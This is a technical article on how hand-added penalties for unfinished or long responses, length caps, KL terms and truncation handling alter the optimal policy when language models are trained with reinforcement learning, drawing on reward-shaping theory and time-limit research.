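# When hand-added termination penalties change which language model behavior is optimal

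## How a language model's response ends during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making actions that lead to good scores more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text. The model receives a prompt, such as a math problem, and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A checking program or a second model scores the response, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

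A language model usually ends a response by producing a special end token, often written EOS for "end of sequence". During training there is also a length cap, a maximum number of tokens, and generation halts there whether or not the model has reached an answer. Engineers then have to decide how to treat a cut-off response. They may count it as wrong, subtract points, or leave it out of training, and some also penalize length well before the cap. These choices change what training maximizes, so they can change which behavior is optimal.

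### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning has a standard formalism, the Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give a clean version for language models. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt $x$ and all the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. The new state is the old prefix with that token appended. If the token is the end token, the process enters an absorbing state, where nothing more happens and no more reward arrives. The score comes once, at that last step:

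$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the end token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the finished response and $R(x,y)$ its score.

Appending a token always works as intended, unlike a robot's movement, which can fail if a wheel slips. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identify this as a key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, since all the randomness comes from the model's own choice of tokens.

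Han and Hu's formula does not include the length cap. They assume that every response eventually ends, and remark that a maximum length enforces this in practice. Other papers include the cap in the definition. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), a state is terminal if the model has chosen the end token or the response has reached the maximum length, and the model receives the reward in both cases. Someone has to choose the score for a cut-off response under either definition, because Han and Hu's leaves that score unspecified and the other requires the scoring function to return one.

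Much of reinforcement learning discounts rewards, counting them for less the later they arrive. Language model training almost never does this, according to Lambert (2025) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A correct answer at token 9,000 therefore receives the same reward as one at token 200, so any preference for brevity has to come from the cap or from a penalty that someone added.

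Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that, because no intermediate token earns a true reward, it is simpler to treat the whole response as a single action than to treat each token as one. Both approaches rank policies the same way because the total reward is the same. The token-level approach is useful when one needs to know the value of a partial response, as when a response is cut off.

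### What training maximizes

The policy, written $\pi$, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, given the prefix. The task reward is the score for what the designer wants, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training reward is the task reward plus every hand-added penalty, and it is the training reward that training pushes up:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[R_{\text{train}}(x, y)],$$

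the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy writes. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward. Since there are two rewards, there can be two different optimal policies, and a model that training has made excellent by the first measure may be second-best by the other.

The value of a prefix, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected future reward from that point if the policy carries on as usual. When the reward is 1 or 0 and comes only at the end, the value is simply the probability that the response will turn out correct. Suppose a half-written solution has a value of 0.7, and the next token commits the model to a method that usually fails, so that the value of the longer prefix is 0.4. The advantage of that token is the difference:

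$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s) = 0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3,$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward after choosing token $a$ in state $s$. An advantage measures how much better or worse a choice did than the policy's average from the same place.

The value of a partial response depends on the token cap as well as on the text. If a response contains 7,900 tokens of sound working but is still some way from the answer, its value may be 0.9 when the cap is much higher. Its value is almost zero when the cap is 8,000 tokens and responses that reach the cap receive zero reward.

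### One update, and the group average

Lambert simplifies the update to the product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make a given token more likely, and the second is a number for how good the outcome was. A positive number makes the token more likely in that context, a negative number makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing.

The advantage is the natural candidate for that number, but nobody knows it exactly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate the value of each prefix. That network is about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train when only the last token carries a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in that paper's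 own training run, and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar R$ is the average reward of the $G$ responses in the group, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) explains that this division can give some prompts more weight than others merely because their rewards vary less.

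In an example group of eight responses, four are correct and score 1, while two wrong ones and two that hit the cap score 0. The average is 0.5, so, leaving out the division for simplicity, each correct response gets +0.5 and each of the others gets −0.5. The two cut-off responses may contain thousands of tokens of good reasoning, and the update makes all of those tokens less likely. If the engineer instead scores cut-off responses at −1, the average falls to 0.25. The correct responses then get +0.75, the wrong ones −0.25 and the cut-off ones −1.25. Penalizing two responses therefore changes the values for all eight, and halves the negative value for finishing with a wrong answer.

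Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing which behavior is optimal. Han and Hu go through the proof that subtracting a number that does not depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, at least when the current model wrote the responses or the software fully corrects for their coming from a different model. The group average does include the response's own reward, but this only shrinks the update by a constant factor, $(G-1)/G$. A penalty applied to only some responses does not cancel out in this way, and whether it changes which behavior is optimal depends on how it is applied.

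Training that compares each response with its group's average also requires rewards to differ within the group. In a small training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 256-token cap cut off every response. All of them failed the check in the same way, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing, though neither the reward function nor the algorithm was at fault. A later version with a 1,024-token cap cut off about 3% of responses, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

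Many training runs carry one more term, the KL penalty. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. Ahmadian and colleagues write the resulting reward as

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

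where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. Its main use is in training on human preferences, where the score comes from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which responses people like. As *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the penalty discourages the policy from drifting into regions where the reward model is unreliable. DeepSeekMath puts the term directly into the loss, the quantity that the software minimizes, instead of into the reward. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have removed it, since a check against a known answer is harder to fool. Where it remains, it is a hand-added penalty too. It moves the optimum toward whatever the reference model already did, response length included.

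### Why engineers write rules for endings

An unfinished response has no reliable score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reconstruction of an early preference-training system, points out that the system's reward model learned to give scores only at the end token, so the reward is undefined without one. The network will still output a number for a truncated text, but Lambert warns that these numbers become unpredictable when truncation is frequent, because the reward model is rating a kind of text unlike its training data. In mathematics, a checker compares the final answer with the known one. A truncated response has usually not reached a final answer, so, as *PAEC* (2026) notes, the checker cannot reliably reward it even where the partial reasoning is useful. About a tenth of the responses in that paper's run hit the length cap early in training.

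Lambert's reason for having a hard cap on response length at all is to use hardware efficiently. Reasoning models can need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for one answer. In a system that waits for a whole batch to finish, one very long response can leave most of the computers idle.

These reasons call for different remedies. When a score is missing, the engineer needs a sensible way to fill the gap or work around it. Computation uses real resources, and the designer may or may not want the finished model to take that into account. In practice the same few rules serve both purposes, which is partly why it is hard to tell from a training recipe what a rule is meant to do.

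Four kinds of rule are common:

- A fixed penalty for a missing end token gives every such response the same low score, −1 in the "EOS trick" that *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* documents.
- The zero rule counts a cut-off answer as a failure, as in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), where a response earns 1 if it is correct and within a length threshold, and 0 otherwise.
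- Masking, also called overlong filtering, leaves the cut-off response out of the policy update, so that its tokens become neither more nor less likely on its account.
- A length penalty deducts more from the training reward the more tokens a response uses, and can bite long before the cap.

### Guess, work or derive

A small example makes the rules comparable. A model faces a type of problem that it can approach in three ways. It can guess, which takes 200 tokens and gives the right answer 60% of the time. It can work carefully, for 6,000 tokens and 85%. Or it can derive the result in full, for 10,000 tokens and 95%. A correct answer pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The KL penalty is absent. With a cap of 8,000 tokens and the zero rule, the expected rewards are these:

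| Strategy | Tokens | Correct if finished | Expected reward, no cap | Expected reward, cap of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 200 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Work carefully | 6,000 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Derive in full | 10,000 | 95% | 0.95 | 0 |

A cap on response length changes which behavior is best, even though the problems and the model's abilities stay the same. Deriving the answer in full is best without a cap, but a full derivation never finishes under the cap, so careful work becomes the best option.

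The cap also changes how training reaches the optimal policy. Suppose the model starts by using each strategy a third of the time. Without a cap, its average reward is 0.80, so guessing has an advantage of −0.20 and training discourages it from the first step. With the cap, the average drops to about 0.48. Guessing then has an advantage of about +0.12 and careful work about +0.37, so training at first encourages both. Training starts to discourage guessing only after the average rises above 0.60. The optimal policy under the cap never guesses, but a run that stops early, or loses its variety of strategies too soon, could still leave the model guessing more than it did at the start.

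The example fixes response lengths, but a real model's lengths vary from one attempt to the next, so a cap usually affects only some of its long derivations. A real model can also learn to write the same derivation in fewer tokens. The example therefore overstates how sharp a cap's effect is, but it lets anyone check which strategy is best under a given rule.

Whether the switch from deriving to careful work is a fault depends on the token limit after training. If the finished product also stops at 8,000 tokens, a full derivation would be cut off for users too, so training has favored the right strategy. If users will get 32,000 tokens, training has removed a strategy that was ten percentage points more accurate because of a limit that no longer applies. A designer might still prefer 85% accuracy at 6,000 tokens to 95% at 10,000, because tokens cost money. That preference is reasonable, but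 it belongs in the task reward as a deliberately chosen penalty on tokens, rather than in a cap set to suit the hardware. It therefore matters both whether a rule changes which strategy is best and whether the designer would have asked for that change.

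## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers who trained simulated robots and game players were adding rewards by hand about two decades before reinforcement learning became common for language models. Many of their tasks gave a reward only at the goal, which a learner that starts out acting at random may never reach. To guide the learner, they added small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, but sometimes the learner collected these rewards and ignored the goal.

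In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar failure in robot soccer, where a robot given a bonus for getting the ball touched it over and over and never tried to score.

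Klassen works through an example with a row of four positions. Each step along the row has a reward of −1, and leaving the row at the right end reaches the goal, which has a reward of 100. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. A step right now has a reward of 2 and a step left still has a reward of −1, so a round trip adds 1 to the total. The learner can repeat the round trip forever and eventually collect more reward than it would get from the goal.

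### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus, and found a form that avoids them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, names the circling bicycle as the failure that motivated their result. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

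$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential and whatever the environment. No other added term is safe in every environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

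On Klassen's row, the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right give the same bonus of 3 for a step right, but they also subtract 3 for a step left. A round trip now gains 2 on the step right and loses 4 on the step left, a net loss of 2, which is the same as without any bonus.

The general proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, add up the extra rewards over $T$ steps:

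$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the learner enters it and subtracted when the learner leaves, so these terms cancel. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ remain. The policy does not affect the starting state $s_0$. If the task goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the ranking of policies does not change.

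Potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, which is more than the theorem guarantees. A policy that is nearly optimal under one reward is therefore nearly optimal under the other, by the same margin. *Reward Shaping* also points out that advantages do not change. The value of a state and the value of each action taken there both fall by the potential $\Phi(s)$, so the difference between them is the same, and a token with an advantage of −0.3 keeps it after shaping.

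Shaping that satisfies the theorem does not always make learning easier. The optimal value of each state looks like the ideal potential, because every best action then earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave that potential to a learner on a 25-by-25 grid. The optimal policy was the same in every case, but when the initial value estimates were all −1 or all 1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 0 it converged fast, though its performance took longer to settle.

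The claim that no other form is safe means, as Parr puts it, that for any extra reward of a different form there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy. Many such rewards still do no harm in a particular task. Ng and colleagues proved the claim for a designer who knows nothing about which states can follow which. Jenner and colleagues showed that partial knowledge often does not help. They fix a map of the possible moves and assume only that, where a state has several possible successors, different actions can lead to different ones. An extra reward is then safe for every task reward only if its discounted total is the same along all endless paths from a given start. Text generation fits their assumption, since each token leads to its own prefix. If the task reward could be anything, knowing exactly how text grows therefore adds no safe bonuses.

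### Episodes that end

The cancellation is incomplete when an episode ends, because there is no next step to subtract the last potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that after $N$ steps the shaped total differs from the original by $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, where the final state $s_N$ depends on the learner's actions.

In his example, a learner at a state with potential 0 chooses between two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, shaping raises their rewards to 1,000 and 110, so the first ending becomes the optimal choice. With discounting, the same reversal occurs for every $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

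Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. In his doctoral thesis, he had instead proposed a shaping reward of zero on the final step. He explains that this fails because the learner keeps the potential of the next-to-last state. If two episodes have next-to-last states with potentials of 1,000 and 10, the same distortion returns. With a final potential of zero, the last step cancels whatever shaping reward the learner had gained or lost.

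The condition also applies to episodes that stop at a step limit, because such an episode can stop in almost any state. Grześ allows the same state to have a potential of zero when it ends one episode and its usual potential when another episode passes through it. (Whether a time limit should count as an ending is a separate question.) Zero is generally safe, but any constant works without discounting, because it changes every episode's return by the same amount. With discounting, a positive constant adds more to the return of episodes that end sooner, and a negative constant subtracts more.

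Müller and Kudenko point out that adding the same constant $c$ to the reward at every step of an endless discounted task doesn't change the optimal policy, because this is shaping with the constant potential $c/(\gamma - 1)$. When episodes can end, the constant can change the optimal policy. A negative constant, such as a length penalty applied at every step, gives the learner a reason to stop early, and a positive one gives it a reason to continue.

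Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, consider tasks that give reward only at a goal. If the potential must be zero at every ending, all attempts that miss the goal receive the same total, so a near miss looks no better than a hopeless attempt. They therefore drop this condition and use two learners. One explores under the resulting distorted reward, and the other learns from the same experience under the original reward, so the final policy still converges to the original optimum. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from actions a different policy chose.

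### Fees and refunds in text generation

Applying Grześ's formula to language models takes only a few steps, which are derived here. Language model training almost never discounts, so $\gamma = 1$, and the extra rewards over a whole response add up to

$$\Phi(\text{final text}) - \Phi(\text{prompt}).$$

The policy does not choose the prompt, so the prompt's potential cannot affect which policy is best. Any change in the best policy depends on the potential of the final text, whether the model ended the text or the length cap cut it off.

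Take a fee of 0.00005 per token. This is a shaping reward in which a prefix of $n$ tokens has a potential of $-0.00005\,n$, so a response of 6,000 tokens pays 0.30 in all. To bring the final potential back to zero, the last step has to refund the 0.30. The earlier example of a model that can guess, work carefully or derive the result in full, with no cap on length, comes out like this:

| Strategy | Tokens | Task reward | With the fee | With the fee refunded |
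|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 200 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Work carefully | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Derive in full | 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The unrefunded fee reverses the order completely. The refunded fee changes nothing about which strategy is best.

The refund has to apply to cut-off responses too. If the training software applies it only when the model produces the end token, a response that hits a cap of 8,000 tokens receives 0.40 less reward than one that ended properly at the same length. The fee then penalizes a missing end token, possibly without anyone intending it.

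In text generation, a given prefix can arise in only one way, by adding its tokens in order. One can therefore write any system of per-token charges as a potential by letting $\Phi$ be the running total of the charges so far. Requiring charges to be "potential-based" thus rules out nothing by itself, and only the condition at the end protects the optimal policy. Jenner and colleagues similarly observe that when at most one path connects any two states, every bonus passes the path-by-path check, including bonuses that change the optimal policy.

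Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe the reverse of a penalty refund, a method that gives a program bonuses for exploring and subtracts all of them at the last step of the episode. They tested it and two other methods that leave the best policy unchanged on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards. None of the three did better than the uncorrected bonus, even though that bonus can change which policy is best.

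### The equal-penalty test

Taking the running total of charges as the potential turns Grześ's condition into a test for any penalty on a final text. Jenner and colleagues proved the discounted counterpart, and we derive the undiscounted version for language models here. Let $C(x, y)$ be the total penalty on response $y$ to prompt $x$, so that the training reward is $R(x,y) - C(x,y)$, and suppose the length cap keeps the number of possible responses finite.

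> Subtracting $C$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every task reward if and only if, for each prompt, $C$ is the same for all responses.

If the penalty lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount, the ranking of policies cannot change. This holds even for a model that can carry out only some of the conceivable policies.

Now suppose that two responses to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$, have different penalties, with $C(b) = C(a) + d$ and $d > 0$. We can choose a task reward that is $d/2$ higher for $b$ than for $a$, and so low for every other response that no difference in penalties could make it the best. The best policy for the task then always writes $b$. In the training reward, the lead of $b$ over $a$ is $d/2 - d = -d/2$, so the best policy in training always writes $a$. The penalty therefore changes the best policy for this task reward, which completes the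 proof.

The task reward in the proof can be realistic. Let $b$ be a long, useful answer that hit the cap one sentence before its end, and let $a$ be a complete answer of little use. If $b$ is worth 0.5 more to the reader and the penalty for a missing end token is 1, the total reward in training is 0.5 higher for $a$.

A penalty for a missing end token fails the test because some responses have the token and others do not. A length penalty that is not offset later fails because lengths differ. A penalty that depends only on the prompt passes. Ng and colleagues note that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies. An engineer can therefore double every reward and subtract 1, which changes the scores for correct and wrong answers from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1. The test does not apply to masking, which adds nothing to the reward, and Bahrpeyma limits the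 shaping guarantees to terms added to a task reward.

When GRPO scores whole responses, it subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. An equal penalty on every response lowers each reward and the average by the same amount, so it cancels out of every advantage. A penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged for every task reward must be equal in this way, so it has no effect on training. A penalty affects training only through differences between responses, and those differences can also change which policy is best.

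### Penalties that only break ties

The test covers every possible task reward, but an engineer usually has just one in mind. For a single task reward, unequal penalties can leave the best policy unchanged. According to Forbes and colleagues, this requires that every action that was best remain best and every action that was worse remain worse. Within those limits, the extra reward can depend on what the learner does, and they prove that some extra rewards of this kind are not potential-based.

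If the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, keeping every penalty between 0 and some maximum below 1 is enough to ensure that every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. This condition is again derived here. It holds because a correct response always has a positive training reward and a wrong one never does. Under the fee of 0.00005 per token and a cap of 10,000 tokens, the total penalty never exceeds 0.50. A correct response of 400 tokens earns 0.98, and a correct one of 3,000 tokens earns 0.85. Provided that a correct response exists within the cap, the fee only affects which correct response is best.

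This still counts as a change by the standard of Forbes and colleagues, because the 3,000-token response is no longer optimal. A designer who cares only about correctness loses nothing, since every policy that is optimal in training is also optimal for the task.

That reassurance depends on the theorems' assumption that a policy can choose the best token for every prefix separately. Because every prefix contains the prompt, the optimal policy can have the right answer to each problem built in and needs no tokens to find it. A real model has a limited number of weights and is given problems it has never seen, so it has to generate tokens to work out which of the possible short answers is correct.

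The model chooses among strategies, such as guessing and deriving, that differ in accuracy and in the penalty they incur. The fee in the table above meets the tie-breaking condition, since it never exceeds 0.50 for any response, but it still ranks guessing above deriving in full. The derivation uses 9,800 more tokens, which add 0.49 to the fee but only 0.35 to accuracy. Keeping a penalty smaller than the reward for a correct answer is therefore not enough to leave the best policy unchanged, because the best policy depends on how the penalty for extra tokens compares with the accuracy they add.

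### Penalties alongside a KL term

When training also includes a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, only one policy is optimal. It spreads its probability over every response the reference model might write, in proportions that depend on the reward, rather than putting it all on the highest-scoring responses.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the formula for a close relative, training with a bonus for randomness. The best policy there gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value. For whole responses and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the corresponding result, derived here, is

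$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left( \frac{R(x,y) - C(x,y)}{\beta} \right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To verify it, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. The expected reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The policy cannot affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

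Penalizing one response by $c$ and leaving another unpenalized multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by $\exp(-c/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model solves a problem correctly the long way 60% of the time and the short way 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 20%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no penalty, the optimal policy almost never gives a wrong answer, and it keeps the reference model's three-to-one preference for the long way, at 75% against 25%. A penalty of 0.2 on the long solution multiplies that ratio by $\exp(-2)$, about 0.135, so the split becomes 29% long and 71% short.

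The same penalty can have a trivial or overwhelming effect, depending on $\beta$, the strength of the KL term. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 0.82, which is a mild reduction. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is about two in a billion, so the optimal policy almost never produces the long solution.

Putting the same penalty on every response to a prompt still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it. A penalty that differs between responses the reference model might write always changes the optimal policy, whatever the task reward, even where the penalty would otherwise only have broken ties. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant can now change the optimal policy too. Switching from scores of 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 doubles the difference between correct and wrong responses, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

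### What other uses of a reward tolerate

People also use rewards for purposes besides finding an optimal policy, and a change that is harmless for one use can matter for another. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes are harmless for each use, for discounted tasks with a potential of zero at terminal states. The table gives the cases relevant to text generation. It leaves out changes that affect only impossible or unreachable moves, and changes that matter only when the outcome of an action is random.

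| Use of the reward | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Finding the set of optimal policies | Potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and any other change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Finding the best policy when training rewards randomness | Potential-based shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
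| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | None |

Of the uses listed, finding the optimal policies allows the most changes to the reward, but an engineer can seldom take full advantage of that. Confirming that a change keeps the same actions best in every state requires knowing which actions are best, and training is supposed to discover that. Skalse and colleagues add that an algorithm may stop short of the optimum, so one might want to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are optimal. Potential-based shaping preserves that ranking if it handles the end of an episode correctly, but a penalty that breaks ties among correct answers generally does not.

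Reward models learn from comparisons of complete episodes. For a language model, the starting states are prompts, and people usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons cannot reveal an offset that changes every score for a prompt by the same amount. The equal-penalty test shows that such an offset is harmless in training.

The refunded fee does not affect which complete response is best, but it can distort comparisons between unfinished ones. For example, software might generate several responses at once and use the reward so far to decide which to abandon. A partial response of 2,000 tokens would have a reward of −0.10 and one of 6,000 tokens would have −0.30, because neither has received its refund yet. The software would tend to drop the longer one.

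## Reaching an ending versus being cut off

An episode can stop because the task is over, as when a robot falls or a language model produces its end token, or because it reaches a time limit before the task is over. Researchers call the first a termination and the second a truncation. Software that treats a truncation as a termination can change which policy is best, even if nobody has added a penalty.

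In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) explained that how a learner should handle a time limit depends on why the limit exists. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, and only the reward collected before the deadline counts. In other cases the task has no deadline, and researchers stop each episode early so that the agent can restart somewhere new and encounter more varied situations.

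### A deadline that belongs to the task

When a task has a real deadline, the value of a state depends on how many steps remain. A position ten steps from the goal is good with fifty steps left and worthless with five. Pardo and colleagues therefore include the remaining time in the agent's input, which they call time-awareness.

Many algorithms learn values by bootstrapping. After each step they move the estimate for the old state toward a target, which they build from the reward $r$ and the current estimate $\hat v$ for the new state $s'$. If an episode lasts $T$ steps and the agent acts at step $t$, the target is

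$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including the deadline,} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s',\, T - t - 1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that can't observe how much time remains may encounter the same state just before the deadline or long before it. The correct value target differs between the two cases, so the agent's estimate settles on an average that is wrong for both.

The simplest example is the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. If the episode lasts ten steps, jumping on the tenth earns 1 in total, jumping on the ninth earns 0, and jumping on the first earns −8. The best policy is to wait nine steps and then jump, which an agent can learn only if it can tell which step it is on.

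Pardo and colleagues conclude that, for any episode longer than one step, an agent without a clock can do no better than stay in A forever. This holds for agents that always act the same way in the same state. A language model samples its tokens from a distribution, and randomness helps a little in two-step episodes, where jumping with probability one half earns 0.25 on average. In longer episodes, random jumping loses on average, so staying in A is best.

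The Two-Goal Gridworld illustrates the averaging. The goals are two opposite corners of a grid, one with a reward of 50 and the other with a reward of 20. Each move subtracts 1, staying in place subtracts nothing, and an episode ends after three steps or at a goal. The agent starts in a random cell. An agent with a clock learns to head for the closest goal if it can get there in time, and otherwise to stay where it is.

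Without a clock, the estimate for a cell next to the larger goal converges to 49, as it should with time to move. From a cell farther away, a move uses up the last step one time in three, so the estimate converges to

$$v(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma \max_{s'} v(s'),$$

where the maximum is over neighboring cells. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they used, this gives about 31 at two steps from the goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. No agent can cover four steps in three, so the last of these cells is really worth 0. Value has leaked into places from which the goal is out of reach, and the agent always sets off for the closest goal, paying for every step, even when it cannot arrive.

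A clock also lets an agent adjust how much risk it takes. In another of their tasks, a car stuck behind a line of traffic must reach an exit nine slots ahead. Staying in line advances it half the time, while overtaking advances it 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of causing a crash. The time-aware agent learned to choose between them based on its position and the time left, while agents without a clock settled on different fixed mixtures of the two.

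### A limit that exists only for training

If the real task has no deadline, the stop at step $T$ says nothing about the state the agent was in. More reward would have followed, and the learner should count an estimate of it. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The target becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended,} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.} \end{cases}$$

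The value of a state equals the reward up to the time limit plus the discounted value of the state the agent is in at that point. Training without the second term optimizes for a shorter task than the intended one.

In the gridworld, this one change produces a third behavior from the same three-step episodes:

| Treatment of the three-step limit | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| An ending, with no clock | Head for the closest goal, even if it is out of reach |
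| An ending, with a clock | Head for the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stay |
| Not an ending | Head for the goal worth 50 |

The contrast is starker on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. The two setups define different tasks, and the robot learned a good solution to each. With a 300-step deadline and a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, a "photo finish" that gains distance but would end in a fall if the simulation continued. With bootstrapping at the time limit, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time.

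### How one signal became two

Most researchers use a standard interface instead of writing their own simulators. For years this was OpenAI's Gym, and now it is Gym's successor, Gymnasium. After each action, Gym returned a single signal named "done", which was true if the episode had stopped for any reason. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programs ignored it, according to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium. In July 2022 the developers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a well-known value-learning algorithm, and found that only one handled time limits correctly.

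Gym version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers had considered less disruptive fixes, such as a special true-or-false value that carried the extra information, but they rejected that one because old programs would have kept running without an error and without using the information. The correct target now multiplies the next state's value by $(1 - \text{terminated})$, where many programs had used $(1 - \text{done})$.

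The terms "termination" and "truncation" do not correspond exactly to reaching a goal and running out of time. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a deadline that is part of the task counts as a termination, and the agent's input must then include the remaining time. A robot that leaves the permitted area can count as truncated, even though no time limit was involved. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) give the example in *Gymnasium* of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best driver may cross the line on a path that would lead to a crash a moment later, whereas if it is a truncation, the best driver keeps to a pace that could continue for more laps, and finishes later.

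*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found significant improvements with one such algorithm on simulated walkers, with the largest gains on the two that reached the limit most readily. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a study of more than 250,000 training runs, found no effect on performance and recommended no special treatment for long limits.

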